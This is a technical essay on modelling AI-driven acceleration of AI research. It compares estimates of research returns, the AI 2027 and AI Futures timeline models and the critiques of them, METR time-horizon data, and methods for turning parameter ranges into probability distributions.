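| Pre-training, earlier estimate | 3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

These figures are rough because the estimates cover different years and the growth of research input may have changed. Still, the choice between two estimates for the whole process moves r from barely above 1 to 2. The cut for computing brings every row below 1, along with all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from paper counts, although the top of their highest interval stays just above 1, at 1.07. A modeller who takes r from the literature without stating a value for σ therefore leaves out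 the assumption that may decide the result.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r could differ from all these estimates. The most worrying one for a forecast with fixed hardware is that software and computing grew together, so some apparent software progress may have come from larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If many advances are like this, r would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing. The first two rows of the table show how much this could matter, since the estimated r for frontier models is more than twice that for small models.

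Existing estimates of r also measure how efficiently models are trained, while the takeoff model needs to know how efficiently they run, since that determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. Nobody knows whether research effort improves the two at similar rates. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better use of tools, so the true r could be higher than estimated.

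Counting authors as labour can bias the estimate of r in either direction. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which came from computer vision, but a count based on language papers leaves out the people who developed them. Such omissions bias the estimate only if the number of missing researchers grew at a different rate from the number counted. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than the companies did. If so, including it would lower the growth of research input and raise their company-based estimate of r above 0.96.

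### Time and teamwork

Even exact values of r and σ would not settle the question if the equations omit something important. The law of motion assumes that every small improvement in software immediately speeds up research, but in practice developers have to build and test a new system before it can help with the next one.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time. He shows that AI capability can reach infinity within a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. For example, if the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If no round can take less than a day, capability may still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however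 large the gain from each round. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

The generation time also affects forecasts of finite speed-ups, and hardly anyone expects an infinite one. In the 17-month example of Chan and colleagues, the last four doublings of software quality take 3.2 months in total. One large training run today takes about as long (up to three months or more, by their estimate), so software would have to improve 16-fold, with each gain feeding back into research, in the time it now takes to train one model.

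We can calculate the effect on the date by keeping their λ and β but letting the AI workforce improve only at fixed intervals. Between upgrades, the same workforce keeps working while ideas get harder to find. Progress first becomes ten times faster after about 27 months if upgrades arrive every three months, and after about 36 months if they arrive every six. The values of r, λ and the initial pace are the same in all three cases.

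Some rounds of improvement don't require a new training run. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run, which may take much less time. Chan and colleagues mention such workarounds but say it is unclear how much these can achieve. They found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back an explosion.

The law of motion also assumes that research can go at any pace if enough researchers work in parallel. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. A factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes even with unlimited engineers, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar limits. Some computations must wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers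 are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work and combine what they learn.

Trammell's model therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing research into tasks and combining the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research input or the capacity to use it in parallel. If that capacity grows at least as fast as research input, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly than research input but faster than the general level of technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

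In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so historical data are little help in estimating the new parameter. Switching to AI researchers could also bring a large one-off improvement, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share their results instantly.

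Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for a fixed period, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Researchers could observe at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Fixing the period helps separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Measuring the whole loop

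With so many uncertain parts, it is tempting to measure the strength of the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model of software efficiency it happens if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1

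Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the same ratio as r. The middle factor covers how well AI can replace people, how much computing the experiments need and anything else that affects AI's usefulness in research. Cunningham and colleagues argue that one can measure this middle factor without knowing the correct formula for combining people, AI and chips. Measuring it directly avoids the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications, at least for now.

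They express AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. By their calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. That is currently too small for self-sustaining acceleration, although they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing.

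The 15% threshold depends on the return to research, however, so the calculation does not avoid the uncertainty about r. If the true return is twice the value used in the calculation and the other factors are unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the estimated 9% exceeds it. A return 62% higher would lower the threshold to 9%. The published rates of software progress, from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year for the whole process, differ by more than 62%.

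Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

We also can't tell from a measurement of today's feedback how strong it will be later. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, total efficiency would only double. The feedback might look strong enough to sustain itself while the improvements last, and then weaken. It can also strengthen as AI learns to do tasks that still require people.

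Rapid progress also does not prove that the loop is already self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of feedback with how quickly research gets harder. In that model, small improvements build on each other from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1. This compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and growing investment can produce rapid progress even if the number is below 1.

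AI companies have started to publish figures on their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development work that AI did on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but the loop's strength depends on how much this speeds up research. AI could write most of the code while experiments or human decisions still limit how fast the research goes.

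Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research, although full automation would depend on this input.

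## How much does the forecast date depend on the curve chosen for AI capability?

Companies publish little data on how much AI accelerates research, so many forecasters extrapolate AI capability instead. They usually measure it by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour. Its 80% horizon is typically about a fifth as long. In early 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anyone who extends this trend has to decide whether later doublings will take as long as earlier ones.

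### A curve that reaches infinity

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had to choose a curve for AI capability when they built the AI 2027 timelines model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than a company's best engineer. By their definition, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

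The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculates how long the horizon takes to grow to the length a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median for that length was ten years of human work, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Both set the current doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months observed since 2019 and the 3.5 months observed since 2024. The model then adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and shortens the total time because AI increasingly helps with the research.

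Each simulated future follows one of three curves. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes equally long. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and on the subexponential curve, each takes 10% more. Lifland gave the superexponential curve a probability of 45% and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave 10% to the subexponential curve and the rest to the exponential one.

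With doublings that get 10% shorter, the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the one after that 3.65 and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

Because 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, the total never exceeds 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around December 2028. The table compares this curve with the exponential one, before any adjustment for cost, speed or AI's help with research. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

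| Doublings | 80% time horizon | Months on the exponential curve | Months on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 months (Jurkovic's requirement) | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16.3 | 10 years (Lifland's requirement) | 73 | 36.9 |
| 20 | 131 years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 135 | 43.1 |

The choice of curve moves the date by 16 months with Jurkovic's requirement and by three years with Lifland's. Lifland requires a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic does, which delays the date by 28 months on the exponential curve but by less than eight on the superexponential one. In the complete model with Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one.

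The time until the curve reaches infinity is the first doubling time divided by the rate at which doublings shorten (4.5 months / 0.1 = 45 months), whatever the starting horizon. If AI systems could so far manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones, a starting horizon sixty billion times shorter, the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months. It would meet Jurkovic's requirement only 15 months later than it does from the 15-minute start.

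### The dispute over the superexponential curve

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, made it a central objection that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. After that date the equation no longer makes sense, and for 2030 it gives a complex number. One could defend the curve as an approximation that holds for a few years, but titotal argues that it would then need strong evidence from data or theory.

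Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the nanosecond example changes one input and wrongly leaves another alone. In their view, the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier and slower point on the same curve. By this rule, a 15-nanosecond system would start with a doubling time of about 16 years and need roughly 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection about starting points, but it gives no reason to believe that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The date depends heavily on that number. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, a rate of 5% gives 51 months and a rate of 15% gives 28 months.

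The main theoretical argument for the curve assumes that an AI system will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length. A horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so this system's horizon would have no upper limit. If AI gets there with a finite amount of progress, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves questioned this argument, because METR grades AI on whether it completes a task, and even an excellent system may fail more often as tasks get longer. In the critique, titotal quotes this passage and adds the objection that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that the AI only has to complete every task that people can.

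To address failure rates, Lifland imagines human coders sped up a hundredfold. If each attempt at a task has only a 2% chance of success, and the coders can tell when they have succeeded, the probability that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. That is above the 80% threshold whatever the length of the task. The example makes an infinite horizon more plausible, but it assumes that the chance of success per attempt does not keep falling as tasks get longer. Even if one accepts the example, it determines only the end of the curve. Lifland concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is near that point, although he thinks an earlier acceleration is more likely.

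His other argument is that very short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, while tasks that last months mostly require planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long project to another. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should therefore take less progress than going from one minute to two. The critique questions whether this holds for language models, because they have far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of year-long ones. Neither side has measured the effect. Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various doublings from his own experience of coding, without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he kept it because he found no equally simple function that fitted his intuitions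 better.

AI 2027 had cited the faster doublings of 2024 and 2025 as a sign of superexponential growth. But titotal pointed out that they could equally be a temporary jump or a new steady rate, and Lifland agreed that they were not strong evidence. Lifland also dropped an argument that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal noted, shorter delays make the trend between release dates look steeper than the underlying progress was. Lifland and Kokotajlo still concluded from the theoretical arguments that they should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%.

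The model also miscalculated how much AI speeds up research. Lifland's median estimates were that AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.1 in 2025 and would multiply it by 8.5 once superhuman coders existed. The program set the multiplier at the halfway point to the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, the multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6, as if AI had slowed research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway and never one below 1. The error made his median date about nine months too early. It also made even the "exponential" runs accelerate strongly, because the model applied the speedup from AI on top of the curve.

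### Six futures from one record

The most general criticism is that METR's record, which had only 11 data points at the time, fits curves with very different forecasts. A superexponential curve fitted to those points, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, gives an infinite horizon before 2030. A gentler accelerating curve, which titotal calls "quadexp", has the same number of fitted parameters and matches the points about equally well, but it puts the 2030 horizon at a few months. The critique also presents six curves, each with a rationale for which data points count, and gives the dates at which they meet the two requirements for a superhuman coder.

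| Story | Jurkovic's requirement (1.5 months) | Lifland's requirement (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, starting from the recent fast rate | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, including help from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential growth continues at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gradually ("quadexp") | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
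| Exponential growth returns to the rate since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The critic endorses none of the six curves and does not treat them as equally likely. Some fit the data only if one discards the oldest points, others only if one treats the newest as a blip. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they agreed with this part of the critique and would have been happy to publish it themselves. They and the critic accept the same evidence but disagree about whether a forecaster should then assign probabilities to the curves.

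Lifland preferred his other method, "benchmarks and gaps", partly because it relies less on the curve. It uses time horizons only for the growth from about 2.7 to 90 hours, which is five doublings. At the method's median doubling time of three months, those doublings take 15 months on the exponential curve and 12 on the superexponential one. The rest of the forecast comes from direct estimates of how long AI will need to overcome further obstacles, such as large codebases and a lack of clear feedback.

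The forecasters also disagree about these estimates. The medians for the further obstacles add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for the forecasters from FutureSearch, a company that took part in the project. Their median dates for the superhuman coder were 2027, 2028 and 2032, respectively. The method depends less on the curve, but more on quantities that nobody has yet been able to observe.

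In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods. He gave growth a 25% chance of being superexponential from the start, rising with the horizon to about 90%. He also replaced the fixed 10% with a range of values, which moved the median by only a month. That small shift is a misleading measure of sensitivity because some runs became faster and others slower, and individual dates can spread out without moving the median. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast.

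By December, corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of Lifland's own, had moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, published that same month, now makes the horizon depend on effective compute instead of directly on the calendar date. The forecast date therefore changes if companies build fewer data centres or if AI speeds up research. The headline milestone is the "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff.

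The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Work on different tasks combines through a CES formula in which more work on one task can barely make up for less on another. Coding labour then combines with compute for experiments, with a σ of about 0.87. In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researchers. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. In all three stages, research effort raises software quality according to the basic model's law of motion.

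After full automation, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves fast enough with effective compute to offset ideas getting harder to find, a comparison much like the one between r and 1. With Lifland's median values, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, and β is 0.315. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. In 38% of his simulations, the taste figure exceeds β and the doublings get shorter.

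The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note on a simpler model. Its developers acknowledge that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. To estimate how fast research taste improves, they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. They also asked 12 people how much better top researchers are than typical researchers at choosing experiments. The time horizon required for an automated coder and the shape of horizon growth depend more on judgment. Lifland's median for the required horizon is 125 years of human work, measured on an extended version of METR's tasks.

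The doubling difficulty growth factor, d, sets the shape of the curve. Each doubling of the horizon needs d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. Growth is exponential at d = 1 and superexponential below it. Lifland's median for d is 0.92. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that a value such as 0.7 would fit the past poorly and seemed too aggressive, but they describe the function and its settings as highly uncertain.

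The effect of d grows with the number of doublings still to come. Getting from 15 minutes to roughly 125 years takes 20 doublings. At d = 1, those 20 doublings require 20 times as many orders of magnitude as the first doubling alone. At d = 0.92 they require about 10 times as many, and at d = 0.90 just under 9. The model also assumes that computing power and research staff grow more slowly in the 2030s. This widens the gap between forecast dates, because a larger requirement takes longer to meet and so runs further into the period of slower growth.

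In the developers' sensitivity analysis, a handful of parameters matter far more than the others, and their website gives these the most prominent controls. The date of the automated coder is most sensitive to the current doubling time, the required horizon and d. Kwa reports in the METR note that changing d alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049, with plain exponential growth giving the later date.

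Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own settings, which include a lower required horizon. Switching to exponential growth moved his forecast for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with the faster trend since 2024, the forecast was 2030. Exponential growth therefore delays the forecast by a year or two if the required horizon is low and horizons are already doubling quickly, but by two decades under less favourable settings.

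The choice of curve also indirectly affects how long it takes to get from the automated coder to superintelligence. That time rises from 2.7 years at d = 0.90 to just over four years when d is near 1. It is also nearly four years when a longer doubling time delays the automated coder by the same amount. So the slower takeoff comes mainly from the later start, when computing power is growing more slowly.

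### A model without time horizons

Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined to determine d. It is hard to say what a task of 125 years even is, or how much help the person doing it would get along the way. In February 2026 he published a model with eight parameters that leaves horizons out. In a slightly rearranged form, its two equations are

dS/dt = [L/(1−f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f/(1−f) = (C·S / E)^v

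Here S is software efficiency, L the number of human researchers, C computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them. The top equation adds computing power as an input to the law of motion. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so at f = 0.5 there are twice as many people on each remaining task, and at f = 0.99 a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much research speeds up with more labour and more computing power. Multiplying the two inputs in this way fixes σ at 1.

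The lower equation describes automation. Its left-hand side is the odds that AI can do a task, which rise from 1 at f = 50% to 99 at f = 99%. The parameter v sets how quickly extra effective compute raises these odds. Automation never reaches 100%, and Kwa left out superexponential growth and superhuman research taste, because he wanted cautious assumptions.

He describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around.

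| Input | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold per year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns to research inputs, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and computing (α+ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Rate at which ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
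| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold yearly until 2029, then ever more slowly |

Kwa drew each uncertain input from a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from zero to a peak and then falls the same way back to zero. He drew the inputs independently, so a high value of one did not make a high value of another more likely. The median forecast for when AI can do 99% of AI research and development was 2032.

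Dropping the time horizon removes d, but the forecast date then depends heavily on v instead. AI needs 4.5 times more effective compute to get from 50% to 73% of tasks at the low end of Kwa's range for 1/v, and 67 times more at the high end. In his sensitivity analysis, v and β delay the date the most, while the other inputs have modest effects.

He hopes to estimate v from "uplift", the factor by which AI raises researchers' output, which in his model equals 1/(1−f). Suppose that AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and that uplift a year later was 1.6, the AI Futures team's figure at the time. Then f had reached 37.5%, and the odds had risen from 0.25 to 0.6. If the odds keep multiplying by 2.4 each year, AI reaches 99% in late 2031. The team later corrected its uplift figure, which is itself a guess, to 1.8. That puts f at 44% and brings the date forward by almost two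 years, to early 2030. Lifland doubts that such estimates are yet more precise than those based on horizons, although he and Kwa agree that better data could plausibly change this by the end of 2026.

### Would any reasonable model give a date before 2036?

Kwa concludes from experiments with this model and variants of the AI Futures Model that "any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036", unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Most central forecasts are consistent with this. The AI Futures Model's medians for automated coding are around 2030, and GATE's median settings give 2034. Davidson's model originally gave a date around 2040, but the AI Futures team updated its inputs and got dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. These forecasts don't independently confirm Kwa's conclusion, because his model simplifies the AI Futures Model,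 which borrowed much from Davidson's.

The claim is weaker if it is meant to cover every reasonable set of inputs. In the METR note, Kwa says that a date after 2036 would need both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns, but his own ranges include such combinations. With 1/v at 3.6, β at 0.9 and every other input at the middle of its range, his equations give 99% automation in 2038. If each triangular distribution peaks at its midpoint, only about one draw in 250 has values at least that high for both inputs. Flat distributions over the same ranges would raise that to one in 31, and a positive correlation between the two inputs would raise it further. Late dates are therefore rare in his simulation partly because of the distributions he chose.

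The forecast date also depends on what counts as a superhuman researcher. The model contains no such system, so Kwa uses 99% automation as the nearest equivalent. With every input at its midpoint, automation reaches 99% around the start of 2033 but 99.9% only in 2037. At 99%, people still do the last 1% of tasks, and in this model they limit the pace of the labour side of research. Kwa would reply that the approach to 100% is deliberately slow and that real AI systems may well take over the final tasks sooner. That is a judgment about the shape of the automation curve, for which he chose a logistic function mainly because it is simple.

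The exceptions are also broad. Kwa uses "wall" to mean something like a slowdown in computing and staff around 2030, combined with no new architecture and no new way to turn resources into better performance. Many people who expect later dates expect something of this kind. Exponential horizon growth, which can give 2049 in the AI Futures Model, is also a reasonable assumption, since METR used it for its own extrapolation. Kwa's result supports only the narrower claim that, if computing keeps growing as he assumes and automation follows his curve, most of the values he considers plausible lead to 99% automation before 2036. Lifland found the model implausibly confident even about 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall view is less certain than the model's output.

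### What the 2026 measurements can settle

For comparison, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was mid-2028 in the most recent AI Futures forecast, from April 2026. Lifland's median in December 2025 was mid-2032, and his 90th percentile was 2085. He set his median about a year and a half later than his model's output because he expected unknown errors and a shortage of training data to cause delays.

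METR's measurements have since made the slower growth curves less plausible. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a 50% horizon of one hour. Doubling every seven months, the average rate since 2019, would have brought the best systems to just under four hours by March 2026. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Horizons have recently grown much faster than the average, whatever curve they follow.

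The same data are weak evidence about whether the doublings are getting shorter. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the exponential and superexponential curves of AI 2027 differ by only 21% after a year. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling choice that had inflated some recent horizons by a similar amount. After 18 months the curves differ by 80%, but by then the 50% horizon is 16 hours on the exponential curve and 29 on the superexponential one, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

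Superexponential growth should also make the doubling time keep falling. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, while the AI Futures team's April update used 4 to 4.5 months. These figures cover different periods and use different methods, so they don't show that growth has slowed, but they don't show a steadily falling doubling time either. Kokotajlo himself leaned towards another explanation for the speed-up since 2024, namely that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. They cannot keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up most of their training compute.

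The answer may also differ between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that horizons are already growing superexponentially for software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI system can keep finding and fixing its mistakes on these tasks, so extra length adds little difficulty. This is the author's judgment about a favourable class of tasks, and it fits Lifland's argument about general skills. It may not apply to research where mistakes are hard to recognise.

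Longer tasks would help distinguish the curves. On the original AI 2027 settings, the 50% horizon in early 2027 would be about 40 hours if growth is exponential and 150 hours if it is superexponential. A reliable set of tasks that take people one to four weeks could detect that difference. But each doubling of task length makes it more expensive to pay people to do the tasks for comparison, and Kokotajlo feared in December 2025 that METR would have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027.

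## Can a range of values be turned into a probability distribution?

A forecaster who can't measure a parameter can often name a range that probably contains it. A Monte Carlo simulation also needs a probability distribution over that range, which sets how often each value is drawn. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned a range into a distribution in 2025 for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They estimated that r, the returns to research effort, will be about 1.2 when AI takes over AI research, and they set the limits of the range at a third of that estimate and three times it, 0.4 and 3.6. Their r already allows for labour being only one of the inputs to research, so in their model software progress accelerates at first if r is above 1.

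If a modeller knows only the two limits and spreads the probability evenly between them, the result depends on which quantity the modeller spreads it over.

| Probability spread evenly over | Median r | r from 0.4 to 0.8 | r above 1 | r from 1.8 to 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2.0 | 13% | 81% | 56% |
| the logarithm of r | 1.2 | 32% | 58% | 32% |
| 1/r | 0.72 | 56% | 33% | 13% |

The share of the range where r exceeds 1 depends on the scale. On the scale of r itself, the range is 3.2 wide and 2.6 of that lies above 1, or 81%. On the logarithmic scale, the share is ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%. On the scale of 1/r, the range runs from 0.28 to 2.5, and r exceeds 1 where 1/r is below 1, so the share is 0.72 out of 2.22, or 33%.

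There are good reasons for using each of these scales. If progress was steady, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. A modeller who knows the growth of research input but is evenly unsure about the growth of software will be evenly unsure about r. If the modeller instead knows the growth of software and is evenly unsure about the growth of research input, the even spread is over 1/r. Economists often work with this inverse, which is the number of doublings of research effort that one doubling of technology requires. For example, the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found with λ set to 1 is a value of 1/r. The inverse also appears in the formula that Davidson and Houlden use for the pace of progress, in which each doubling of software multiplies the time for the next one by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p measures how much additional parallel labour speeds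 up research.

The logarithmic scale is suitable when errors multiply. Davidson and Houlden, who chose it, had reached their 1.2 largely by multiplying an estimate for computer vision by a series of corrections. An even spread over the logarithm of r is also an even spread over the logarithm of 1/r, so the modeller doesn't have to choose between r and its inverse. But an even spread on this scale is still an opinion about r, because it implies that r is exactly as likely to lie between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 1.8 and 3.6.

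### The principle of indifference

Spreading probability evenly follows the principle of indifference, an old rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule works well for a die, whose six faces differ only in their markings. A continuous quantity has no such list of equal cases, so someone has to decide which intervals count as equal.

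The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published an example of the problem in 1889. He asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Picking the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference gives 1/3. Picking a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle gives 1/4.

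The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the puzzle has a solution if someone throws long straws at the circle from a distance. The thrower's aim is too poor for the circle's exact position or size to affect the answer, and only 1/2 meets that condition. Jaynes solved the problem by adding information about how the chords are produced. We have no comparable information about r. It has one true value in a given setting, and nobody knows of a process that selected it.

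An even spread can also be a strong claim. Some researchers inferred from the early appearance of life on Earth that life starts easily. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) traces one version of this argument to a uniform prior on the probability that life begins, which puts most of its weight on moderate values and almost none on extreme ones. The suggested remedy is to work out what else a prior implies and ask whether one believes it. For r, the two outer columns of the table allow this check. Someone who thinks values below 0.8 are much less likely than values above 1.8 has a reason to prefer the uniform scale, but that reason is a belief about r rather than ignorance.

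### Jeffreys priors and maximum entropy

Statisticians have proposed rules meant to avoid an arbitrary choice of scale. The best known is Harold Jeffreys's 1946 proposal to make the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Fisher information measures how sharply an observation can be expected to distinguish a parameter value from nearby values. The rule gives the same prior whether the modeller starts from r, its logarithm or 1/r.

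However, Fisher information depends on how a study measures the parameter. If the study measures r with an error of the same size at every value, the Jeffreys prior is uniform in r, and the chance that r exceeds 1 is 81%. If the error is a fixed percentage of r, the prior is uniform in the logarithm of r, and the chance is 58%. If the study measures 1/r with a constant error, the chance is 33%. The rule therefore replaces a choice of scale with an assumption about measurement. With several parameters, the rule uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and may give no answer. Under steady growth, for example, the data cannot separate λ from β, so the determinant is zero for every pair of values.

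Jaynes favoured another rule, maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the rule selects the most spread-out distribution that agrees with everything the modeller claims to know. For a die with a known average score, the rule gives a definite answer. For a continuous quantity, entropy depends on the scale used to express the quantity, so Jaynes had to measure it relative to a reference distribution that represents complete ignorance. Choosing that reference is the same problem the rule was meant to solve. If the modeller knows only that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, maximum entropy gives a probability of 81%, 58% or 33% that r exceeds 1, depending on the reference.

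The rule is more useful when the modeller knows more than the range, such as the median. If the median is 1.2, the most spread-out distribution puts half of the probability on each side of it, and the chance that r exceeds 1 becomes 63% on the scale of r, 58% on the logarithmic scale and 55% on the scale of 1/r. The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 48 percentage points to about eight. So if one accepts Davidson and Houlden's median, the 58% that follows from their distribution depends little on their choice of scale.

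The result then depends on how accurate the median is. Their last correction lowered it from 1.7 to 1.2 because they assumed improvements would be harder to find by the time AI takes over the research. Without that correction, and with the same factor of three in each direction, the chance that r exceeds 1 would be 74%.

### Which inputs go together?

Even a well-chosen distribution for each parameter does not settle how the parameters vary together. Most simulations draw them independently.

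In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it gets out of each unit of computing. In his simulation, the requirement on tasks holds in 85% of draws, the requirement on efficiency in 56%, and both together in 49%. He drew the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. With the individual percentages unchanged, both requirements could hold in as few as 41% of draws if the link between them were as negative as possible, or as many as 56% if it were as positive as possible. There is some reason to expect a positive link, since the pace of algorithmic progress affects both requirements, and an error in measuring that pace could make both look easier, or both look harder, to meet than they are.

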